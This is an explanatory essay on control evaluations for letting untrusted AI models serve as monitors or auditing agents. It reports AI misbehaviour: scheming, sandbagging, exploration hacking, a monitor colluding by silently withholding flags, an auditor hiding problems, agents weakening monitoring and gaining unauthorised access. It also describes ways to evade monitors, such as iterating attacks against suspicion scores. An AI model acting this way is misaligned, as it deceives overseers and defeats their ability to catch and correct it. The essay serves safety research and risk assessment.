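# Control evaluations as evidence for letting untrusted AI models monitor or audit

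## What a control evaluation is and what it is meant to decide

AI companies use their own models to supervise other models. One model reads what a coding assistant did and flags anything suspicious. Another probes a newly trained model for bad behaviour and reports what it finds. Before giving a model a job of this kind, a developer can run a *control evaluation*, which tests whether the safeguards around the model would hold if it deliberately tried to defeat them. Nobody can learn a model's intentions by asking it, so a *red team* plays the adversary and directs the model to try to defeat the safeguards, which a *blue team* designs and defends. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and two colleagues set out the idea in a December 2023 paper on what they called AI control.

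A control evaluation is meant to help decide whether a model that its developer does not fully trust should do supervisory work. Companies already face this decision. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to help develop future ones. Claude models generate training data and write research code. They also monitor agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, on Anthropic's infrastructure. And they assess the alignment of newly trained models, meaning how well the models' aims match those their developers intended. In the worst case the paper describes, a Claude model undermines this work and the next generation is less safe as a result.

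OpenAI does this too. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now monitors all internal deployments in which its models use tools. *How we measure alignment* describes agents that look for misbehaviour in other models, and OpenAI plans to make the agents' findings a core part of its argument that a model is safe.

### The models and the roles

An *untrusted model* is a model that might be working against its developers. A company's newest and strongest model is untrusted on the day it finishes training, even without evidence against it, because nobody has yet ruled that possibility out. A *trusted model* is one that people judge very unlikely to be working against its developers, usually because it is weaker and less able to scheme. Anthropic's practice fits this pattern. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Diario TI's comparison of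 how the three companies watch their agents, reports that Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch.

But a model too weak to follow a clever piece of code cannot tell whether the code hides sabotage, and the gap between a weak monitor and the agents it checks widens as the agents get stronger. This is the main reason a developer would consider using an untrusted model as the monitor. The strongest model is likely to be the best at understanding another strong model's work, but it is also the model the developer knows least about.

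A *monitor* is a model that reads another model's actions or outputs and flags suspicious ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an OpenAI monitor that checks an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised actions. When it flags something, another agent investigates. An *auditing agent* investigates another model for hidden goals or bad behaviour and reports what it finds. OpenAI's auditing agents can change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. They have caught models fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user.

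A monitor or auditing agent can cause harm by leaving something out, whereas an agent doing ordinary work such as programming has to do something to cause harm, and whatever it does may leave a trace. A missing flag looks the same whether the monitor saw nothing, misread what it saw, or deliberately withheld the flag.

### Scheming, and the trouble with testing for it

Keeping quiet on purpose is an instance of *scheming*, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as the covert and strategic pursuit of unintended goals. A model that openly pursues the wrong goal is misaligned but not scheming, and its developers can see the problem and correct it. A model that blurts out one lie isn't scheming either, because it has no plan. A schemer conceals its aims and acts on them when the risk of discovery is low or the gain is worth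 the risk. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers the tracks. From the outside, this trader looks as lawful as an honest one and more effective.

That comparison explains why developers cannot settle the matter by watching a model behave well. They also have to account for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test. For instance, a model may notice that a tool has returned something no real system would, and conclude that the scenario is fake. A schemer that recognizes a test will behave well during it. Recognition can also make models behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

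A control evaluation avoids part of this difficulty. The red team tells or trains the model to attack, so the result does not depend on whether the model would have chosen to attack when it thought it was unobserved. The result still depends on the model attacking as well as it can. *Elicitation* means bringing out a model's full ability at a task, for example by training it on good worked solutions before measuring it. A model can resist this by *sandbagging*, which means concealing its true ability, as when it reports that it cannot find a flaw that it could find. A model can also resist elicitation that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In *exploration hacking*, the model steers what it tries so as to influence what the training teaches it. If it never attempts the better strategy, no reward ever strengthens that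 strategy.

Detection methods are hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows for certain what flaws those models have. Researchers therefore often test the methods on a *model organism* (a term borrowed from laboratory biology), which is a model they have deliberately given a known flaw. For example, Treutlein and colleagues trained models to sabotage Anthropic to see whether an audit would pick them out.

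### How the exercise runs

Balesni and colleagues propose an adversarial procedure with a red team, a blue team and a judge. The blue team first describes its safeguards and argues that they would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model tried to subvert them. The teams then go through a cycle.

1. The red team lists the safety properties that it expects the model could violate despite the safeguards. It picks the most important one, proposes tests that would reveal a violation, and suggests a strategy of attack.
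2. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge decides whether such a violation would be serious enough to sink the overall safety argument, whether the tests would really detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If the answer to any of these is no, the red team has to come back with something else.
3. The red team runs the tests, and the judge weighs the evidence.
4. If the safeguards held, the red team moves on to its next proposal. If they failed, the blue team has to change them, and a new round begins.

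The cycle stops when the red team has no proposal left that the judge will accept. The developer can then deploy the model with the latest version of the safeguards. The red team may keep making proposals after deployment, and the judge can pause or restrict the deployment if a new one looks severe enough. Balesni and colleagues offered this procedure as an outline and noted that nobody had tried it extensively in practice.

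How much a control evaluation's result means depends largely on which attacks the judge rules fair. If the red team may assume anything, including kinds of access the model will never have, no system passes and a failure means little. If the red team may try only what the blue team thought of in advance, a pass also means little. In one illustration, the judge rejects two attacks because the model could never be in a position to carry them out, then accepts a cruder version that a model might plausibly attempt in deployment, which succeeds.

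Another of their illustrations involves a model that monitors the outputs of untrusted models. The red team lists ways a supervised model might trick the monitor. Some of them work, so the blue team retrains the monitor. The red team then proposes a different family of tricks, one of which works, and the blue team retrains the monitor again. When the red team finds yet another family and the blue team proposes more retraining, the judge decides that this cycle will keep repeating. The judge gives the blue team one month to find a defence that withstands the whole pattern of attacks. If it can't, it must base its safety argument on something else.

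The monitor in this story can be fooled, but a test of an untrusted monitor must also suppose that it *wants* the supervised model to get away with something. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, defines a control evaluation as one in which a human red team controls all the untrusted models in a scenario, and warns that a misaligned monitor could collude with the model it watches. If the agent and its monitor are both untrusted, the red team controls both. The blue team has to show that the rest of the system (a trusted model that rereads a sample, restrictions on what the agent can access, people who check the monitor's work) is enough even if the monitor colludes.

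### Where the result goes

A passed control evaluation is evidence in a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adopted the format from six British industries that already use it. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that safety cases had become part of its process.

In the framework of Clymer and colleagues, developers first state the setting, meaning exactly what they want to deploy and where. They then turn the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen into a list of specific unacceptable outcomes. For example, they might propose a monitor that reads the transcripts of in-house coding agents for three months, cannot reach the internet, and sends its flags to a person. One unacceptable outcome might be that an agent copies a model's weights (the learned numbers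 that make up the model) out of the company without anyone noticing. Developers next ask how each part of the system could cause such an outcome alone, and then how several parts could do so together, because a safety case for the monitor based only on the individual parts would miss collusion.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available to a developer into four kinds: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Control evaluations support the second argument. The developer makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that some of the models will follow their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and then tries to show that even this strategy fails.

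Balesni and colleagues break the overall risk into factors, which makes it easier to see what such a demonstration contributes:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

"Harm" means an unacceptable outcome that the model causes by scheming, at any time from training to retirement. It excludes accidents and misuse by people. Under this definition, the equation is exact and doesn't assume that the factors are independent, because a model can cause such harm only if it schemes, and can scheme only if it is able to.

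Developers estimate whether a model can scheme by measuring how well it reasons about its own situation and about the people overseeing it. To estimate whether it will scheme, they place it in situations that would tempt a schemer to reveal itself, or they look for traces of deceptive reasoning inside the network. A control evaluation provides evidence only about the chance of harm if the model does scheme, which depends on the model's skill at doing damage and on the safeguards in its way. The red team makes the model behave as a schemer from the start, so no amount of red-teaming can show whether the model would have schemed unprompted.

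An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A developer wants to use a new model as a monitor and will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues mention as a possible threshold. Its staff estimate a 50% chance that the model can scheme and a 10% chance that it will if it can. Before any control evaluation, they guess that a scheming monitor would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The red team then finds several weaknesses, and the blue team fixes them. After the last round, everyone agrees to lower that 20% estimate to 1%.

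| | Can scheme | Will scheme, if it can | Harm, if it schemes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Repaired safeguards | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Repaired safeguards, scheming taken as certain | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The repairs cut the risk by a factor of twenty and bring it under the threshold. But a sceptical regulator who rejects the 50% and the 10%, and treats the model as a certain schemer, would calculate a risk ten times the threshold from the same test result. To satisfy the regulator by control alone, the developer would have to reduce the chance of harm from a scheming monitor to 0.1%. Decision-makers can therefore disagree widely about whether a passed test is enough, even if they differ only on figures that the test did not measure.

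Real cases will not have such neat figures. Balesni and colleagues think that numerical estimates would at present very likely be badly calibrated, and they use the equation to organise the reasoning. The 1% in the example is especially hard to estimate, because the red team produces a *null result*, a test in which no failure was found, and turning that into a probability takes further argument. Part of that argument may rest on a *margin of safety*, the gap between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause the harm. If a monitor would have to deceive two careful reviewers in a row, and it rarely deceives one even under full elicitation, the margin is comfortable.

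In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) make a similar division. They sort the evidence about in-house models into means, motive and opportunity, and place control evaluations under opportunity. They count technical skill at doing damage as means, whereas Balesni and colleagues include it in the chance of harm if the model schemes. Neither group treats control evaluations as evidence about motive. Delaney and colleagues also call the rate at which models get past the safeguards a direct measure of the remaining opportunity, but this holds only if the red team attacked at least as well as the model could.

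### Competence, honesty and survival

Discussions of AI monitors and auditors often conflate three questions: whether the model is competent at the role, whether it is honest, and whether the system remains safe if it is not. Each question needs its own evidence, because the answer to one can be good while the answer to another is bad.

Competence is the easiest to measure. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report what fraction of known bad behaviours a monitor flags and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 490 of 500 planted acts of sabotage and rarely raises a false alarm. That excellent score is not evidence of honesty, since a scheming monitor would also try to score well in order to be deployed. A high score may even increase the harm such a monitor could do, because people who have seen it will check the monitor's work less often. Most of the monitor example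 in Balesni and colleagues also concerns competence, since its rounds of tricks and retraining test whether an outsider can fool the monitor.

Honesty here means that the model uses its full competence even when it could gain by holding back. Evidence of honesty comes from alignment assessments, the model's record in real use, and attempts to read its internal workings. This evidence bears on the equation's term for the chance that the model will scheme if it can. A weak trusted model may be very honest and still be a poor monitor, because it can truthfully report that it saw nothing wrong in work it did not understand.

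Survival is the question that a control evaluation can address. If a monitor stays silent about every act of sabotage, the developer has to survive roughly the risk it would have faced with no monitor, plus any extra risk it accepted because it believed it had one. For example, it may have let agents run for longer without human review or given them access to more sensitive systems. A developer that accepted no extra risk would pass a control evaluation easily, but its monitor would be contributing very little. A fair test therefore has to give agents the extra freedom that the monitor's presence is supposed to justify.

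An auditing agent's report feeds into the estimate of whether a *different* model will scheme, so a false report puts a wrong number in that model's safety case, possibly months before any harm occurs. A company that accepts such a report largely on the agent's word has also moved from control towards what Clymer and colleagues call deference, which assumes that the AI adviser judges at least as reliably as human decision-makers and that it can be trusted to give its honest judgement. A control evaluation of the auditing agent can show only that the people and checks around it would catch a false report before anyone acted on it, which supports neither assumption.

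## The case that a passed test can justify a limited role

Clymer and colleagues explain their four kinds of safety argument with a story about a robber and a diamond. One reason to expect that the diamond will not disappear is that the robber is in jail. This argument doesn't depend on the robber's character, and the jailers can test it by hiring experienced escape artists, giving them the floor plans and the guards' rota, and seeing whether anyone gets out. If they all fail, the robber will very probably fail too.

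The case for letting an untrusted model work as a monitor has the same form:

1. Nobody can yet verify a model's goals well enough to base a decision on them.
2. A developer can list the unacceptable outcomes that a model in the proposed role could cause, and can test whether the model could bring them about if it tried.
3. A red team directing the model attacks the safeguards at least as well as the model would on its own.
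4. The red team attacked the real safeguards and failed to bring about any outcome on the list.
5. In deployment the model will be no more capable, its role no wider and the safeguards no weaker than they were in the test.

The model would therefore very probably fail too, whatever its goals, so the developer can give it the role for as long as premise 5 holds.

Premise 1 is largely undisputed. Balesni and colleagues think a safety case cannot currently rest mainly on a model's alignment, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong argument for alignment or whether it can be done. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's in-house monitors to find their weaknesses. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, from July 2026, reports that developers often use one copy of a possibly misaligned model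 to oversee another, and that there is so far no way to establish trust in the monitor.

The conclusion does not depend on premise 1, which only explains why a developer would take this route. A more cautious developer could refuse to build or deploy any very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* concedes that control is less conservative than refusing, but prefers control because it looks much more achievable in the political situation its author expects.

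The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is less demanding than it may seem. The red team only has to find one attack that is about as likely to succeed as the best attack the model would come up with. It can also use the model's own skill. In a worked example by Balesni and colleagues, the red team may prompt and retrain the untrusted model to carry out strategies that people have designed. If the model does not hold back, the red team benefits from its skill at execution, and the people only have to match it at planning.

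### Why the red team may have the upper hand

Balesni and colleagues give four reasons why a red team may currently be better at defeating safeguards than the model is. The red team can try again after a failure, know things the model doesn't (such as the company's security procedures), use tools the model lacks, and get help from trusted models.

In a test, the attacker's biggest advantage is probably the chance to try again. An AISI experiment on a small coding task gives some idea of how much this helps. A monitor rated attacks for suspiciousness from 0 to 100, with a low score meaning that the attack looked innocent. When software produced many separate attacks, the lowest scores in three runs were 14, 15 and 18. When it could build on its earlier attempts, the lowest score was 3 in all three runs. Each run used 150,000 queries, and AISI points out that a deployed agent could not learn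 from the monitor's feedback in this way.

A deployed model is at this disadvantage only if somebody notices its failures. Usually somebody will, but Balesni and colleagues mention safeguards that respond to suspicious behaviour by quietly handing the work to a trusted model for a while. If nobody investigates, a scheming model could fail many times without consequences. An untrusted monitor has even more cover, because a flag it deliberately withholds looks like an honest mistake. To keep the red team's advantage, the developer has to treat the monitor's failure to flag something it should have caught as a possible attack, and be willing to stop using the monitor.

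Clymer and colleagues give a formula that shows how much the response matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and ends in discovery with probability *c*, and that the developer shuts the system down at the first discovery. A model that keeps trying will then succeed before anyone catches it with probability

P(success before discovery) = s / (s + c)

Balesni and colleagues give a worked example, with hypothetical figures, of an agent that prepares training data for other models and might poison it. Automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks it flags, so 1.495% get through. Half of those fail because the agent makes a mistake, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed. The safeguards catch about 98.5% of attacks. If the developer shuts the agent down at the first discovery, the formula therefore gives it about a 0.75%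 chance of ever succeeding, so repeated attempts barely help it. If the developer instead let it continue after every failure, and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would give it a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that fails without being noticed may learn something about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model a generous number of practice attempts in the test before measuring its success rate.

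The red team's advantage in knowledge over the model is easier to lose. The agent in the worked example can read the company's code repositories and internal messages, where employees may well discuss how they watch their agents. A monitor that sees only the transcripts it has to rate would learn much less. Balesni and colleagues recommend keeping the details of safeguards secret and preventing copies of a model from sharing what they learn.

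Extra tools, such as a search engine, help the red team only while the model under test lacks them. Trusted models are usually weaker than the model under test, so their help can narrow the red team's gap in ability but may not close it.

None of this proves that the red team is better than the model at finding attacks. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate it, and they doubt it will stay true once models are capable enough. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers can defend the claim for moderately capable systems, but perhaps not for systems whose work exceeds what people can do. Even then, they note, a system busy with its assigned work can't spend all its computing power on planning an escape. AISI warned that agents may soon beat human experts at finding attacks, in which case a monitor that stops the red team might still fail against a misaligned agent.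 The argument therefore holds only for a limited time, which a developer can extend by giving the model fewer resources.

### What a limited role changes

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, identifies the main difficulty as superhuman strategies, which people could not have thought of themselves or could not recognise as harmful while they were happening. The room for such strategies depends on the model's role. Even the best chess player in the world can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game has too few moves for brilliance to matter. Similarly, a model that reads a transcript and returns a number has much less room for superhuman strategies than one that runs a company's computers.

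Narrow outputs help because many abilities need a channel to work through. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that only sorts items into categories and has no space to write out its reasoning, so it has no opportunity to persuade anyone. If the developer lets the monitor add a paragraph explaining each rating, the red team has to test whether the monitor could use that paragraph to talk a reviewer out of looking. Narrow inputs also help, because a monitor that starts afresh with each transcript can't remember which of its earlier misses people noticed.

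Limiting a model to a few possible outputs also makes premise 2 easier to defend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that a narrower scope makes undesired outcomes easier to define, though still not easy. A monitor that returns only a rating can err by rating a harmful action too low or a harmless one too high, and the red team can examine both errors thoroughly. Nobody could write a comparable list of possible errors for an agent with a command line and a company email account.

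If the monitor also has no power to act, it can do serious harm only by letting another model's harmful action through or by wasting people's time with false alarms. Limiting the monitor's role doesn't make the agent it watches any safer. In one diagram, Clymer and colleagues treat the agent as hostile and the monitor as reliable, but say the monitor's reliability needs its own justification. The developer can't assume that an untrusted monitor is reliable. The limited role guarantees only that the monitor can contribute nothing to a joint attack beyond silence, misleading ratings and whatever it can signal through them.

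A developer could also let an untrusted monitor approve only the actions that people can reverse, and require a person's approval for the rest. Some monitoring systems block a dangerous action before it happens, and others let actions go ahead and shut the agent down if one turns out to be bad. Shutting the agent down afterward is reasonable for a code change that an engineer can undo the next morning, but it is a poor choice for deleting the only copy of a database or sending a model's weights outside the company.

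Finally, people can review a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they review 2% of them and always recognise sabotage when they see it (the 2% is invented, and perfect recognition is optimistic). If the agent needs 150 separate acts of sabotage to do serious harm, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is about 95%. If it needs only one, the chance is 2%. Sampling therefore protects well against harm that takes many acts, but the developer has to rule out a single disastrous act in some other way, such as restricting the agent's access.

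All these limits reduce what a model can be used for. Clymer and colleagues rate isolation, which leaves a model only a few closely watched channels to the world, as strong evidence of safety. They consider it of little use for very capable systems, however, because most intellectual work requires contact with the world. But a monitor needs very little contact to read and rate a transcript, so a developer can restrict it severely without making it useless.

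### A monitor's flag and an auditor's clearance

An auditing agent whose report clears a new model for release has few of these limits. It designs its own tests, so its inputs are broad and it partly chooses them. Its output is a long document meant to persuade people. It may have no formal power to release a model, but if the company releases every model with a clean report, the auditor in effect makes the decision.

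People also have less opportunity to correct an auditor than a monitor. A monitor makes thousands of small judgements, so people can check a sample to learn something about the rest, whereas an auditor makes one large judgement about each model. A reviewer can check that the conversations quoted in the auditor's report took place and were described fairly, but can't tell from the report which questions the auditor avoided. By the time anyone discovers the omission, customers may be using the model, or the company may have used it to train the next one.

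To pass a control evaluation with an untrusted AI as the auditor, the people and checks around it would have to catch even the most misleading report it could write, which would be hard. Clymer and colleagues observe that deferring to an AI adviser is most useful when developers can't evaluate the matter themselves, which is also when they are least likely to notice a false report.

The developer can make the auditor's role more like a monitor's by letting its report delay a release but never count in favour of one. A false alarm then wastes some time, and if the auditor hides a problem, the company is roughly where it would have been without the auditor. The argument for a limited role applies fairly well to such an auditor. It no longer applies once staff start to treat a clean report as good news, which they will be tempted to do because reassurance is much of what a company wants from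 an audit.

### The margin of safety

Premises 3 and 5 are uncertain. The red team may have missed a better attack, and the model may become more capable after the test, for example because someone builds better software around it. A margin of safety gives the developer some protection against both.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, or on the separate skills the task requires. They illustrate this with a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks, ending in a real-world cyberattack that the model carries out by itself. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can complete and the version that would cause the harm.

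When testing a monitor, the developer could make the red team's task easier by removing safeguards. In the invented example below, the red team controls an agent and its monitor and tries to get sabotaged code into use, first with almost no safeguards and then with more and more. It tests two different models.

| Checks the attack has to get past | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
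| The untrusted monitor only | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| The monitor and a trusted model | 31 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| The monitor, a trusted model and a hurried engineer | 9 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The monitor, a trusted model and a careful engineer (the real safeguards) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A developer who ran only the full test would see no difference between the models, since each failed all 50 attempts. But Model A sometimes succeeds when the engineer is in a hurry, which happens in practice, so a slightly better attack or model could be enough to beat the full test. Model B has trouble with the trusted model alone and would have to improve a great deal. Its result is a much better reason to go ahead, although how much 50 failures can show is a separate statistical question.

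The developer can also build a margin into the test by giving the red team advantages the model won't have. In the illustration by Balesni and colleagues, the judge who accepts the cruder attack knows that a deployed model would get less feedback than the red team, and counts the difference as a reasonable margin. If the red team's advantage is too large, safe systems will fail the test.

A margin measured this way is only as reliable as its scale. Clymer and colleagues would ideally measure dangerous abilities on a continuous scale, but the rows of such a table may not be evenly spaced. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew. Balesni and colleagues suggest evaluating models at regular steps in general capability to reveal unexpected jumps or unexplained drops. A developer who relies on a margin should therefore measure it again for every new model and expect it to shrink.

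### Whether the monitor is any good

An obvious objection is that this argument proves too little. A monitor that gave every transcript the same rating would be useless, but it could still pass a control evaluation if the other safeguards were strong enough.

In their worked example, Balesni and colleagues openly set aside the rate of false alarms and how well the agent does its assigned work, because the purpose of a control evaluation for a safety case isn't to get useful work out of the model. The developer measures the monitor's competence separately, by counting how many planted attacks it catches.

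*Monitoring benchmark for AI control* does this for several models. On its hard set of attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 71%, GPT-5 caught 11% and the small GPT-5-nano caught none. The monitors detected most attacks, and the weaker results came mainly from not rating them as suspicious enough to count as caught. These models are from 2025, and current ones may score quite differently, but the gaps show how much a developer can give up by choosing a weaker monitor because it is easier to trust.

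With both measurements, the developer has a fairly good case for using the stronger model. If the monitor is honest, it catches attacks a weaker one would miss. If it is scheming, the developer loses that benefit and relies on the other safeguards, which have already withstood a red team that had the monitor on its side. The developer can go ahead without knowing which is true, as long as it gives the agents no more freedom than they had in the test.

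The two measurements are harder to separate for an auditor that clears models for release. A model with a hidden goal gets a clean report and is released whether the auditor honestly overlooks the goal or deliberately conceals it. Checks for deliberately false reports therefore also have to catch honest mistakes, and the more often the auditor makes such mistakes, the more of the auditing those checks have to do.

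## The case that a passed test cannot carry the decision

Some of the best reasons to doubt a passed control evaluation come from people who argue for control. In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine an evaluation that puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%. They think the real chance would probably be 5% to 20%, because the evaluation might have missed good attacks or underestimated the models.

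That correction would reverse the decision in the earlier example, where the developer accepted a risk of catastrophe of up to 0.1%. With the repaired safeguards, a scheming monitor had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which made the overall risk 0.05%. If that chance is instead 5% to 20%, the overall risk is 0.25% to 1%. Even the lower figure is over the threshold, and the upper one equals the risk before the repairs.

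In the interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), Greenblatt put the existential risk at about 5% even if developers have control and have seen no evidence of serious misalignment. He considered this a substantial improvement on doing nothing, but still a high risk.

A passed control evaluation shows that a particular group of people failed to defeat a particular set of safeguards. To conclude that the model would fail too, the developer has to make assumptions that the test mostly can't check.

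### Six assumptions

Balesni and colleagues set out the assumptions behind a control argument. The first is that the list of unacceptable outcomes is complete. The red team tries to cause only the outcomes on the list, so the safeguards can pass without being tested against one that is missing. Balesni and colleagues suggest consulting varied experts and revising the list regularly, but know of no agreed procedure for making sure it is complete.

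Testers can easily overlook a case. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight, so these were not cases of scheming, but a scheming model would actively look for cases the testers had missed.

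The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. A monitor that copes with short transcripts in a test may do much worse on the record of an agent's whole working day. Balesni and colleagues think some mismatch is unavoidable and expect it to grow as models take on more complex work. A monitor's measured miss rate also depends on the choice of test attacks. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's rate on the same tasks ranged from 0.5% or less to 23%, depending only on how testers prepared the attacks. They argue that a developer must separately justify treating such a rate as evidence about real use, and that how to do this convincingly remains an open problem.

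Sometimes the red team attacks only part of the real system. Three days after Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out, the company clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. A test like that can't find a weakness in how the components work together.

Another assumption is that elicitation brought out close to the model's full ability. If the model held back, or the red team didn't know how to get the best from it, the developer tested its safeguards against a weaker attacker than the model it is about to deploy. Researchers have tested ways to catch a model that hides its ability, but even an honest model can be stronger than its test results show, because elicitation methods keep improving and someone may get much more out of the same weights six months later.

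The red team also has to be better than the model at defeating the safeguards, and Balesni and colleagues admit they know of no reliable way to show this. If it isn't better, its failure doesn't show that the model would fail too, and the comparison with the robber and the diamond doesn't hold. The red team also has to want to find flaws, even when a flaw would delay a release.

Even a sound test describes the safeguards only as they were at the time. Balesni and colleagues expect human reviewers to become less vigilant during long periods without incidents, and a working system produces such periods. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that companies trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, which may remove protection. They also point out that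 when a company swaps in a new model, the monitoring rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

Safeguards have already weakened without anyone intending it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. Monitored models can also weaken safeguards themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* covers two cases in October 2026, both during routine coding. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks, which repeat part of the test for as long as the model is in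 use.

Finally, the test result is relevant only if nobody steals the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards. Limiting the model's role doesn't protect against this, because even if the developer allows its monitor to return only a rating, the thief gets a general-purpose model and can give it any job. Balesni and colleagues say that security has to match the interest of the most capable attackers, including nation-states.

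These doubts add up. Suppose that a developer is 90% sure of each of the six assumptions, and that they are independent (both suppositions are invented). It should be only about 53% sure that all six hold. Suppose also that a scheming monitor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if they all hold, and the original 20% if any of them fails. The developer's estimate should then be about 10%, which is within Greenblatt and Shlegeris's range. This is pessimistic, because one false assumption will rarely undo everything the repairs achieved. But running the same test again won't bring the estimate down to 1%, because the doubt is mostly about the assumptions.

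### When the model is better than the people attacking

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect that models will eventually be too powerful for anyone to reliably evaluate whether the safeguards would hold. People and trusted models have limited abilities, and if the strongest models get too far ahead of them, both the safeguards and the test become less reliable.

How much a developer can learn from a passed test depends on how likely the red team was to find a hole if one existed. In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its safeguards have a hole the model could exploit. If a red team that would find such a hole nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If a red team that would find it only one time in ten finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

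Directing the model itself to attack has limited value because people have to know what to ask for. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry about abilities so far beyond people's that a human team couldn't match them, or couldn't understand the results, even with months of work and good tools. They think a red team would struggle to bring out such abilities or even estimate them. Most of these abilities, such as superhuman skill at the board game Go, wouldn't be dangerous. The dangerous areas they name are hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or conceptual arguments.

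An auditing agent could use persuasion and slanted results throughout its report, so the developer may have to stop relying on human red teams to test auditors while those teams are still adequate for testing monitors.

The gap between models and experts in hacking may already be closing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a simulated attack on a company network that AISI spent five months building. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model would get past people watching for it, but it is a good reason not to assume that a human red team is the better attacker. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the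 US government's main AI agency, warns that agents better than the best humans at almost everything could arrive soon.

Filan pointed out to Greenblatt and Shlegeris that the model may be smarter than anyone on the red team, or good at different things. Shlegeris replied that the red team's extra attempts and information might be a very large advantage. Greenblatt agreed, but said the advantage becomes more doubtful if models can think for long periods in ways people can't read. He thought it about 60% likely that models' reasoning would become much harder to interpret than it was in 2024.

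Critics and defenders of control largely agree about its main limitations. *The Case Against AI Control Research* objects that work on control concerns only the first AI systems able to transform the world and does not aim to generalise to more powerful ones. A defender of control called this a reasonable account of its main limitations, but argued that stopping early schemers still deserved a substantial share of safety research. The defender may well be right about research priorities, but the limitation still matters to a developer deciding whether to trust a test, because a pass for one model is a poor guide to a much stronger successor.

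### Who scores the test

Somebody has to judge whether each attack got past the safeguards. People can do this for a few dozen attacks. If there are thousands, each with a long transcript, the developer will want a model to read them, and the model best able to understand them may well be the newest one.

If an untrusted model scores the control evaluation, the argument becomes circular. The developer wants to know whether an untrusted model can safely judge other models' work, and it would be relying on an untrusted model's judgment to find out. The developer could run a second control evaluation to check the judge, but someone or something would have to score that one too.

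Having people recheck some of the scores may not catch a judge that falsifies them. Suppose that 6 of 200 attacks succeeded and a scheming judge recorded all 6 as failures. If people recheck 20 attacks at random, they have about a 53% chance of seeing none of the 6. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to recheck about 78, which is much of the work the judge was meant to save them.

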